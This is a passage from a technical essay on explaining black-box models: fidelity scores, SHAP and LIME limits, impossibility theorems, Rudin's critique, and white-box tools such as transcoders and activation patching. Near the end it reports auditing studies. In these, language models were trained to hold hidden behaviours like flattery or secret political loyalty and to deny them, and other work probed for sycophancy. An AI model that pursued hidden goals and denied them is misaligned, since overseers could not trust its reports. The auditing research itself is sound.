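The alternative is to let the model write a new answer and measure how far it is from the original. Kang and colleagues mention similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) as one option. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) uses a Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. The method alters the prompt, measures how far the output moves, and fits a linear formula to those distances, giving more weight to prompts similar to the original.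 The same procedure works for models that edit images on instruction.

Embedding distances between answers usually change little under paraphrase, but they don't show how the answers differ. An answer that contradicts the original can be as far from it as one that is off topic. The distance can also be small when the change in meaning is large. "The usual dose is 500 mg" differs from the original answer by only one digit, so many embeddings would probably place the two close together. An explanation fitted to such distances could give a low score to the word in the prompt that keeps the model from recommending an overdose.

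Both measures work better on short, closed questions. If the answer is either "true" or "false", the log-odds of "true" capture nearly everything that matters. High fidelity is also easier to achieve on short prompts. One of Dehghani's fidelity tests uses the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", which has six words and so only 64 possible masks. Even a good result on it would be weak evidence of fidelity on prompts of a thousand words.

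Random sampling adds noise to any measure that depends on newly written answers. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Let $V$ be the variance of the average score across masks, and $N$ the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt. Even a perfect explanation can then have an R² of only

$$\frac{V}{V + N/n}$$

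when the program averages $n$ answers per mask. If $V$ and $N$ are equal, the limit is 0.50 with one answer and 0.91 with ten, which takes ten times as many queries. The log-probability of a fixed answer has no such noise because a program can calculate it without generating anything. But the original answer was itself one random draw, and another draw might lead to a different explanation. Some services also return only text, in which case this score isn't available.

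Many recent models write long reasoning before they answer, which leaves three options, all with drawbacks:

- **Keep the original reasoning and mask only the prompt.** The reasoning may already contain the answer, so the score hardly moves and the prompt looks unimportant.
- **Score the reasoning and the answer together.** If the reasoning has 2,000 tokens and the answer has five, the answer accounts for about 0.25% of the average, and the score mainly measures how the model words its reasoning.
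- **Let the model reason afresh for every mask.** This comes closest to what happens in use, but it brings back the sampling noise and is expensive. At 2,000 tokens each, the 21,504 queries that SPEX needs for a short input add up to 43 million tokens.

### Concepts as features

A concept is a feature that a person would name, such as "the review praises the acting" or "there is a child in the picture". Concepts can capture what individual words and image patches miss, since a sentence can praise the acting in many ways. But deleting a word or painting over a patch usually doesn't remove a concept cleanly, so concept-based explanations need realistic edits to the input.

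Liu and colleagues' method works with LIME, Kernel SHAP and two methods that produce rules. For text, a language model proposes a few concepts, four in one film review. For images, a segmentation model outlines the objects. The method then picks random combinations of concepts, uses a generator to create an input for each, and fits the explanation as usual.

The explanations were tested by using them to predict whether the model's output would stay the same after an edit. Kernel SHAP with concepts was right 82% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Combining it with the rules raised this to between 87% and 93%. Earlier concept-based methods scored between 66% and 85%. These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how often the output stayed the same. If it stayed the same after 80% of the edits, always guessing "same" would be 80% accurate.

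They also compared concepts with ordinary features by removing the most important ones first. On 250 yes-or-no questions about pictures, this lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 24.5 percentage points for ordinary LIME and 40.7 for LIME with concepts. Like other deletion tests, this one checks only the ranking.

A set of concepts is complete if knowing which of them are present is enough to recover the model's outputs. The ratio at the start of this section measures how complete a set is. Suppose a model gives scores of 3 and 1 to two reviews that praise the acting, and −1 and −3 to two that don't. The group averages are 2 and −2, so the concept accounts for 4 of the total variance of 5. No formula based on this concept alone can have an R² above 0.8 on these reviews. To get closer, an explanation would need a feature that separates strong praise from faint praise.

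The edit test doesn't measure completeness, because every edited input starts from the same original. Two reviews by different people can share all four concepts and still get very different scores. To estimate completeness, one can label many real inputs with the concepts, fit a flexible model that predicts the black box's outputs from the labels, and calculate R² on held-out inputs. With four yes-or-no concepts, the flexible model is a table of 16 averages. If its R² is low, the concepts omit something the black box uses, and neither more samples nor interaction terms will recover it. Adding concepts raises the limit on fidelity, but 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so the table would be mostly empty and the explanation would again depend on a simpler formula, such as a sum.

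## What a high-fidelity explanation does and does not show

Suppose an explanation has well-chosen features and an R² of 0.95. It is tempting to conclude that it shows how the model behaves and why. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The explanation's formula matches the model's outputs on the inputs that somebody tested.
2. It also matches them on other inputs.
3. Its scores answer the questions people have about the model, such as whether a higher income would have won an applicant the loan.
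4. The features with high scores are the model's reasons for its output.

R² measures only the match on tested inputs. The other claims can be true, but each needs evidence of its own.

### Inputs nobody tested

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and several that use gradients, all fit a linear formula to the model around one input. They differ in how they measure error and in the distribution of altered inputs they use, called the neighbourhood.

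Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the model does not belong to the family of formulas used for explanations, no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood. Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the family and $\ell$ for the error on one input, and define the distance from the model to the family as

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x) .$$

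The smallest worst-case error that any formula in the family can achieve is $d$, so every formula has an error of at least $d$ on some input. However good an explanation is in one neighbourhood, we can find such an input and choose another neighbourhood that contains it.

For example, the model $f(x) = x^2$, for $x$ between 0 and 4, can be explained at $x = 3$ by the tangent line $6x - 9$. Within 0.1 of $x = 3$, the tangent is off by at most 0.01. The straight line with the smallest worst-case error over the whole range is $4x - 2$, which is off by 2 at $x = 0$, 2 and 4. The tangent must therefore be off by at least 2 somewhere in the range, and at $x = 0$ it is off by 9.

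This theorem may have little practical content, because the bad neighbourhood may be a single strange input that the model never receives, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such inputs are. A bank that wants to explain ordinary loan decisions can test its explanations on ordinary applications. But when an explanation comes from masks, it is tested on strange inputs instead of ordinary ones.

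Han and colleagues use sine waves to show how misleading masks can be. For the model $\sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$, removing the feature by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 0. A score of 0 therefore matches the model exactly on every mask, even though the output is 1 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$.

They found a milder version of the problem in a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 demographic, economic and health measures. They altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and two methods that multiply gradients by the input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best.

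The theorem's one exception is a model that is itself linear, for which $d$ is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues checked this with a linear regression on the same data and found that the methods still returned two different kinds of score. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, while the others returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If income has a weight of 2 and an applicant earns 30 units, the first kind of score is 2 and the second is 60. Both are correct, but reading 60 as the effect of one more unit of income overstates that effect by a factor of 30.

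### Questions the scores cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some scores can't answer a simple question at all, namely what the model's output does when one feature changes a little. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores have local accuracy, so they add up to the output minus its average over a baseline, such as the training data.
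- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a white-box method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the input being explained, then multiplies the average by the distance between them.

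In an invented example, four loan models use only the applicant's income band, and the five bands are equally common. One applicant is in band 3, and every model gives her a 0.5 probability of approval. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone determines its score, which is 0.5 minus the model's average output.

| Model | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 (applicant) | Band 4 | Band 5 | SHAP score of income |
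| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Moving up to band 4 would help the applicant under model A, hurt her under model B and make no difference under model C, but all three explanations give income the same score. Model D matches model A in bands 2 to 4, but its explanation gives income the opposite score. Each explanation also has perfect fidelity on masks. For models A, B and C, the explanations correctly predict 0.5 when income is present and 0.4 when it is absent.

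The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user has to decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. Let the sensitivity be the user's lowest chance of answering "rising" for any model that rises there, and the specificity her lowest chance of answering "falling" for any model that falls. Then, whatever rule she uses,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity} .$$

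Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the scores can beat these guesses. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "flat" and "changing".

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the input, and the baseline must include some values outside the small interval that the question is about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include models that combine either behaviour inside the interval with a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't. The proof works the same way as the table. It fixes the model's behaviour near the input, then changes the model elsewhere to give the score any chosen value.

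The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues shows that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues show something stronger, that the scores can fail in exactly the neighbourhood the user asked about. The plain gradient doesn't have this weakness, because it always gives the right answer for small enough changes.

### Worst cases and trained models

The definitions of sensitivity and specificity use the worst model in the set, which nobody would train deliberately. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is $x = 1$. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

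With $n = 2$ and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the average output is $0.64a$, so the score is $(a - 1) - 0.64a = 0.36a - 1$. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when $a$ exceeds 2.78. About 31% of the random models have $a$ between these values, so their score is negative even though raising $x$ raises the output.

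However, the result depends on the baseline more than the proposition implies. If every baseline value is 0.8, the average of $x^2$ is still 0.64, which is between 1/2 and 1, so the stated condition holds. The score is then $0.36a - 0.2$, which has the wrong sign for only about 2% of the models.

The experiments are better evidence about trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables and three of them sets of images. They asked two questions about single features, with changes of up to 10% of the feature's range:

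- Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it?
- Does changing the feature move the output unusually far?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on images.

Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so the results are only weak evidence about explanations that use patches. LIME did well on tables, but the version tested drew its samples by adding a little noise to the input, which made its score close to a local slope. A version that removes features measures something different and might not have done as well.

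SHAP scores divide the difference between one output and the average output among the features, and in the loan example they do that correctly. People also use them to predict changes, though a defender of SHAP could argue that they were never meant to predict small ones. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on how well the treatment worked. A score of zero doesn't support that conclusion, since a feature's main effect and its interactions can cancel.

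### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question before querying the model. For the loan applicant, a single query is enough. When income band 3 is changed to band 4, an output of 0.6 means a higher income would help, 0.3 means it would hurt, and 0.5 means it would make no difference.

A question that covers many possible changes can take many direct queries to answer. Suppose a model's output might be flat except for one narrow spike, and a user wants to find any output change of 0.01 within a feature range of 0.05. If the output never changes faster than the feature does, the spike must be about 0.02 wide at its base. A random query then hits it with probability 0.4, and five queries find it 92% of the time. For ten features that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. SPEX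 uses about as many to explain one short text.

This advice also assumes that the user knows what to ask. Someone with a model that has 200 columns may not know which ones matter, and a list of scores is a reasonable way to choose the first few to test. But if the scores leave out an important column, the user won't think to test it.

### Equal outputs from different computations

A high fidelity score can also be mistaken for evidence of how a model reaches its predictions. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through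 race's correlations with age and criminal history. Because of those correlations, a formula that contains race can match COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS never uses race.

The formula could still correctly describe who gets high scores, which may matter to a court regardless of how the system computes them. Rudin suggests calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that name fits well here.

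If race were one of the model's inputs, someone with black-box access could change it in a record, keep age and criminal history fixed, and see whether the output changes. This would distinguish two models that give the same outputs on real records but use different columns, though not two models that give the same outputs on every possible record.

For example, suppose two loan models receive the same two columns. One column records whether the applicant has missed a payment. The other is a warning flag that the bank's software normally sets after a missed payment. The direct model refuses anybody who has missed a payment. The correcting model first copies the flag as its answer, then compares it with the payment column and reverses the answer if they differ.

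| Missed payment | Flag | Direct model refuses | Correcting model's first answer | Correcting model refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | no |

The two models make the same decisions in all four rows, so every black-box method must give them the same explanation. That explanation attributes the decisions entirely to the missed payment and not at all to the flag, with an R² of 1. This accurately describes the direct model's computation, but not that of the correcting model, which starts from the flag every time.

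The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict decisions, because the explanation is right on every input. It does matter to an engineer who wants to change the model, since removing the checking step to save time would make the correcting model start refusing people because of the flag alone.

How a model computes its outputs also matters when it has too many possible inputs to test. Thirty yes-or-no columns allow more than a billion records, so two models can agree on every record tested and differ on the rest because they compute their outputs differently. Reading the models' internals may show whether they differ when more queries can't.

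Some researchers compare the reasons for a surrogate's and its target's outputs, as well as the outputs themselves. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists two ways to do this. One is to apply a method such as SHAP to both models and count how many top features they share. If the surrogate's top three are race, age and the current charge, and the target's are age, past arrests and the current charge, the overlap is two out of three. The other is to compare counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that reverse a decision, to see whether the two models have similar decision boundaries.

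These comparisons can reveal that a surrogate relies on a different column from the black box, as in the COMPAS example. But SHAP scores and counterfactuals are both computed from a model's outputs, so the direct and correcting loan models would match perfectly on both tests. Overlap in SHAP scores also means little if the scores describe either model poorly.

Even a correct explanation of how a model makes its predictions would not show that the relationships it uses hold in the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that 42% of 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME drew conclusions about the data rather than the model.

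### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin goes further and argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with a model they can understand in the first place. She reasons that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which 10% can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

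The loan example is an exception to the claim that explanations must be wrong. The rule "Refuse anybody who has missed a payment" is simpler than the correcting model and matches it perfectly. This strengthens Rudin's advice, because the bank could use the rule instead of the model. Her argument is weaker against local explanations, because a formula can be almost exact for applicants similar to one person and useless for everybody else. Such a formula explains the decision about that person well but can't replace the model.

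Rudin's practical case doesn't depend on the claim about perfect fidelity. According to her, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. A judge can also see at once that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime, and can allow for it. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

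She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model that people can follow.

The case for using an interpretable model instead of a black box is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, where additive models come close to black boxes in accuracy. Rudin thinks image recognition can also be made interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy. It is much harder to see what an interpretable alternative to a large language model would be. Her advice is also meant for people who choose the model, and a customer or outside auditor who can only query a company's system cannot replace it.

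### Approximations with a known error

An explanation can be useful even if it is wrong in places. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin by comparing explanations to scientific models, which help people understand even though they simplify. It says users should track where an explanation departs from the black-box model, state the conditions under which the explanation holds, and test the explanation's predictions.

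An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time can still be reliable for cases outside a known group if all the disagreements fall within that group. Suppose an explanation agrees with a loan model on 900 of 1,000 applicants, and all 100 disagreements are among the 150 who are self-employed. The explanation matches the model on the other 850, so a user knows to distrust it only for self-employed applicants. If the disagreements have no pattern, the user doesn't know when to distrust the explanation, and Rudin's worry remains. The user can still query the model to check whether the explanation matches its decision on a particular applicant, but a match doesn't prove that the explanation gives the correct reasons.

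In *SIDEs*, the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan (2024) gives a test for telling useful simplifications from misleading ones. She starts from the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result, and physicists know to use other equations at high pressure. She contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. That simplification shifted blame from highways to farms, so it distorted what people were using the model to decide.

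An error of the same size can be harmless in one loan decision and serious in another. Suppose a bank approves applicants whom its model scores at 0.5 or higher, and an explanation's predictions of that score are off by up to 0.1. The explanation would still correctly predict approval for an applicant with a score of 0.9, but it could wrongly predict rejection for one with a score of 0.52.

Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations often fail her test, though she thinks researchers can improve them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also defends such explanations, but the criticisms it tries to answer include studies with worrying results about how well people and AI systems perform together when the people receive these explanations.

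There is also a mathematical reason to state where an explanation holds. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation tells someone who already knows the model's output for one input. They start with all the models that could have produced that output, then keep only those that would have received the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, and they measure a set's complexity by how well its members can fit random labels.

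Under this definition, a perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative. "The output is 0.5 because the output is 0.5" matches the model but rules nothing out. A gradient is very informative about a linear model, since the output and the gradient together determine the whole function. If the model can also have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient is no longer informative, because it may describe only a ripple. SHAP scores are informative about decision trees with few levels, but not about decision trees in general.

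Günther and colleagues conclude that, without further information, such explanations of complex models are meaningless. That seems too strong, because they treat every function in a huge set as a possible model. Training may rarely produce models whose outputs vary wildly between nearby inputs, though someone would have to check this for the model in question. Their remedies are more useful. The developer can disclose how smooth or simple the model is, or the explanation can cover a region around the input instead of a single point.

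An auditor with black-box access can partly achieve such a regional explanation. She specifies a neighbourhood, fits the formula, then sends the model 1,000 new random inputs from that neighbourhood and records the largest error. If the largest error is 0.04, she can be 95% confident that the formula is off by more than 0.04 on fewer than 0.3% of the inputs in the neighbourhood, weighted by how often her sampling produces them. This holds for any kind of model, but the formula could still be off by more than 0.04 for a real applicant.

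## What access to a model's internals adds

Querying the direct loan model and the correcting one cannot distinguish them, because they refuse the same applicants, but anyone who can read the two programs can see the difference. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need white-box access partly for reasons like this. Explanations based on queries alone depend on the inputs chosen, and they often fail to identify which features cause an output. Casper and colleagues also cite a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which an accurate explanation must correctly reflect the reason for an output, the system's process, or both. A high R² on outputs does not show that an explanation meets this standard.

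The case for white-box methods is that a model's internals make some calculations exact or much less computationally intensive, let people change one component and leave the rest alone, contain features that nobody had to choose in advance, and can provide evidence about untested inputs.

### Exact and cheaper calculation

The Shapley formula sums over every subset of features, so someone who can only query a model with 200 features has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, computes them exactly by reading the splits. Whether a record reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so every other feature has a Shapley value of zero for that leaf. Shapley values also add up across leaves and trees, so a program can compute them for each leaf separately and sum the results. A model with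 500 trees of depth 6 has at most 32,000 leaves, and the path to each leaf tests at most six features, which have 64 subsets. That makes about two million small calculations for each reference record, compared with $2^{200}$ for the general formula.

TreeSHAP's Shapley values are exact only for a chosen definition of an "absent" feature. One version fills in absent features with values from reference records. Another follows both branches of a split on an absent feature and weights them by the share of training records that went each way, which only roughly approximates the conditional expectation given the features that are present. TreeSHAP removes the sampling error of Kernel SHAP, but it still gives one number per feature and so has all the limits of an additive explanation.

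Gradients save even more work. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values, so estimating the slope for each one by queries takes 150,529 queries. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gets all the slopes in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few queries. The gradient also shows how small changes to the input affect the output, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot do, according to the impossibility theorem. A query is better for finding the effect of deleting a word, because it measures the effect exactly and a gradient only estimates it.

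An explanation that uses gradients doesn't necessarily depend on what the network has learned. The best-known example is guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU unit. Its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights. The plain gradient's maps do change, but a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

### Changing one component

Activation patching runs a model on one input, saves an internal value, and then runs the model on a second input with the saved value replacing the corresponding one. If the output changes, the difference between the two inputs affects the output at least partly through that value.

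Suppose an applicant has never missed a payment, but her flag is set by mistake. The correcting model initially refuses her, then reverses that answer when its comparison step detects a mismatch with the payment column. If we patch in the comparison result from an applicant whose two columns agree, the model no longer reverses its answer and refuses her. The direct model has no such step to patch, so this single intervention distinguishes the two models, which no number of queries could do.

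Patching can also mislead. If an auditor changes the correcting model's first answer from "approve" to "refuse" for an applicant with no missed payment and no flag, the later comparison step finds a mismatch and reverses the answer, so the applicant still gets her loan. The auditor might conclude that the first answer plays no part, although every decision starts from it. Its effect would show only if the auditor also held the comparison at its old value. Components interact, as words do, so one score per component has the same weakness as one score per word. Patched states are also often off-distribution, because they combine internal values in ways the model would never produce by itself.

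Researchers often use interventions to find a small set of components that accounts for most of a model's behavior. This set approximates the model, so researchers still have to measure its fidelity. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the part of a language model's computation, at a given size, that best approximates the full output. They found that a small part, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most likely next tokens), though it does not reproduce the whole model.

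### Features found inside the model

An explanation that uses words or patches can't reproduce behaviour that depends on something else. A sparse autoencoder looks for features in the model's own activations. It writes the list of activations $a$ at some layer as

$$a \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j ,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_j$ are directions that the autoencoder learned from many texts, and only a few of the strengths $z_j$ are above zero for any one text. It might rebuild 2,000 activations from 50 directions out of 16,000, for example. A person or another language model then looks at the texts in which a direction is active and names it, perhaps "legal disclaimers".

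Breaking an activation into a sum of directions is another additive explanation, but it explains an activation instead of an output. Researchers don't have to guess beforehand that the model treats "never fails" as a unit. They still have to guess what each direction means, and the sum never matches the activation exactly.

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which connect such features to explain one prediction. The graphs use transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer, producing the layer's output from its input (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In the cross-layer version, a feature at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers. Replacing the feed-forward layers with transcoders gives a replacement model, which is a surrogate in the sense used so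 far, but much larger.

To explain the model's output on one prompt, a program holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. It also adds a correction wherever the transcoders' output differs from the real layer's. With these fixed, the features active on the prompt affect one another linearly, so the program can draw a graph of their effects. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the output and the corrections (called error nodes), and each edge shows the direct effect of one node on another. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph does not show how the model computed them.

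In this form, the corrections guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt it explains, much as local accuracy guarantees that Shapley values add up to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when transcoder reconstructions replace the activations completely, without corrections, the most likely next token matches the original model's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text.

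One can also measure how much of a graph's influence runs through its error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. With the best one, 61.7% of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes only through features. A more lenient score, computed from each node's incoming influence separately, is 0.902. Both figures can hold because small losses compound along a path. If every step keeps 90.2% of the influence, about 60% is left after five steps.

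### Inputs nobody has tried

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can prove that a model has a failure but, without further assumptions, can't prove that it has none. Inspecting the model's internals can sometimes prove that a failure is absent. For example, if no split in a decision tree tests the column for race, the tree doesn't use that column for any applicant, including those nobody has tested. An auditor who relies on random queries can only show that failures are rare among the inputs she samples.

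For language models, Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. An auditor could train a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model could not adjust its answers to the user's politics. A set of test conversations could never establish that.

If a classifier can't find a user's politics in a language model's internals, that is some evidence that the model doesn't pander, but this result is unlikely. A model that has just read "as a lifelong conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact, because it may need it for a sensible reply. Finding the information doesn't show that the model panders, and failing to find it may only mean that the classifier was too simple. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and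 that nobody has yet scaled thorough analysis to large models.

### Comparisons on one task

If the aim is to predict a model's outputs, internals help only by adding information that queries haven't already provided. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, make this precise. Let $D$ be the queries and answers so far, $V$ any explanation the model has given in words, $W$ the reading from a white-box tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's output on it. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the listed information, then

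$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)} .$$

$I$ measures how much the white-box reading reveals about the output beyond everything else. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the queries already determine the output, $I$ is zero.

Zhong and colleagues then measured the gain. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some copies learned to give the true reason for their decisions, some a false one, and some learned no explanation. A larger language model received ten random records with the copy's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. Another model applied the rule to new records, and the table gives the percentage of decisions it predicted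 correctly.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True reasons | False reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients and relevance patching (a gradient-based method related to activation patching) helped by about 3 to 5 points when the copy gave no reasons or false ones. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs did not reliably help. When the copy gave true reasons, asking it worked best.

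Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each tool's scores distinguished the fields in the hidden rule from the others. Gradients and relevance patching had AUCs above 0.79, but autoencoder features were at chance, around 0.50. Those features mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt rather than which ones the copy used.

Even the advantage of gradients shrank as the number of queries rose. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching was ahead by about 10 points when the copies gave no reasons or false ones. A script built with the knowledge that the rule was a tree took a vote among the trees consistent with the ten decisions. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 without white-box access, roughly level with gradients. The test also used random queries, while a person with black-box access can choose them. Querying a record and then changing its ten fields one at a time takes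 eleven queries and shows which fields can change the decision on their own.

Results from larger models are similar. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tools, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 51.6–58.0%.

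White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the versions that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference on versions trained on example conversations. One tool, which pushes the model's activations in an "honest" direction, lowered success to 22.3%. The test measures whether an agent can find a behaviour, not whether it can reproduce the model's outputs. The results also depend on how well the agent uses its tools, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the agent then failed to use.

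The benefit can also depend on what is hidden in the model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. All three white-box methods helped it find racial biases, but activation steering made it worse at finding age biases.

A white-box method gave more consistent results than a black-box one in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which examines racial bias in judicial decisions. The black-box method changed the prompt, either by rewriting it in a different dialect or by stating the speaker's race. The white-box method added a direction associated with race to the model's activations, and was tested with two such directions derived from different datasets. Its results varied less between the two directions than the black-box results did between the two prompt changes. This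 consistency doesn't show that the white-box method is more faithful, because the model may really respond differently to dialect and to stated race. If it does, the disagreement between the two prompts reflects the model's actual behavior.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) provides the comparison closest to the R² used so far. Liu and Yang trained small neural networks on simulated patients with a known relationship planted in the data, then asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to write a formula that reproduced each network. It could run calculations with either the network's weights or only its predictions. The formulas written from predictions alone had an R² between 0.92 and 0.98 and matched those written with the weights in every condition tested both ways. When GPT-6 Astra had the weights but could not run calculations, it did much worse, recovering a planted interaction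 in only one of three runs on networks with 3,457 weights.

Liu and Yang contrast their results with a study of small radiotherapy networks, in which black-box access with no tools and few requests did worse than reading the weights. Both results fit the bound above. A small network answers thousands of queries in a second, and those answers reveal nearly everything about its outputs, so reading the weights adds little. The weights matter more when queries are scarce or when the goal is to repair the model. Liu and Yang also tried repair, with less success. In the best runs by GPT-6 Astra, the correction for a mistreated group was close to its target but also shifted the predictions for other patients.

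### A blinded audit by queries alone

Simulated networks may be unusually easy to describe, so Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, repeated the exercise with real patients. They used the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical facts about each of 19,435 people. On the earlier patients, they trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes, death within six months, and death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models:

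- One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom.
- One reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- One added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without being told which were flawed. It could write code to query a model but received only the model's predictions. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

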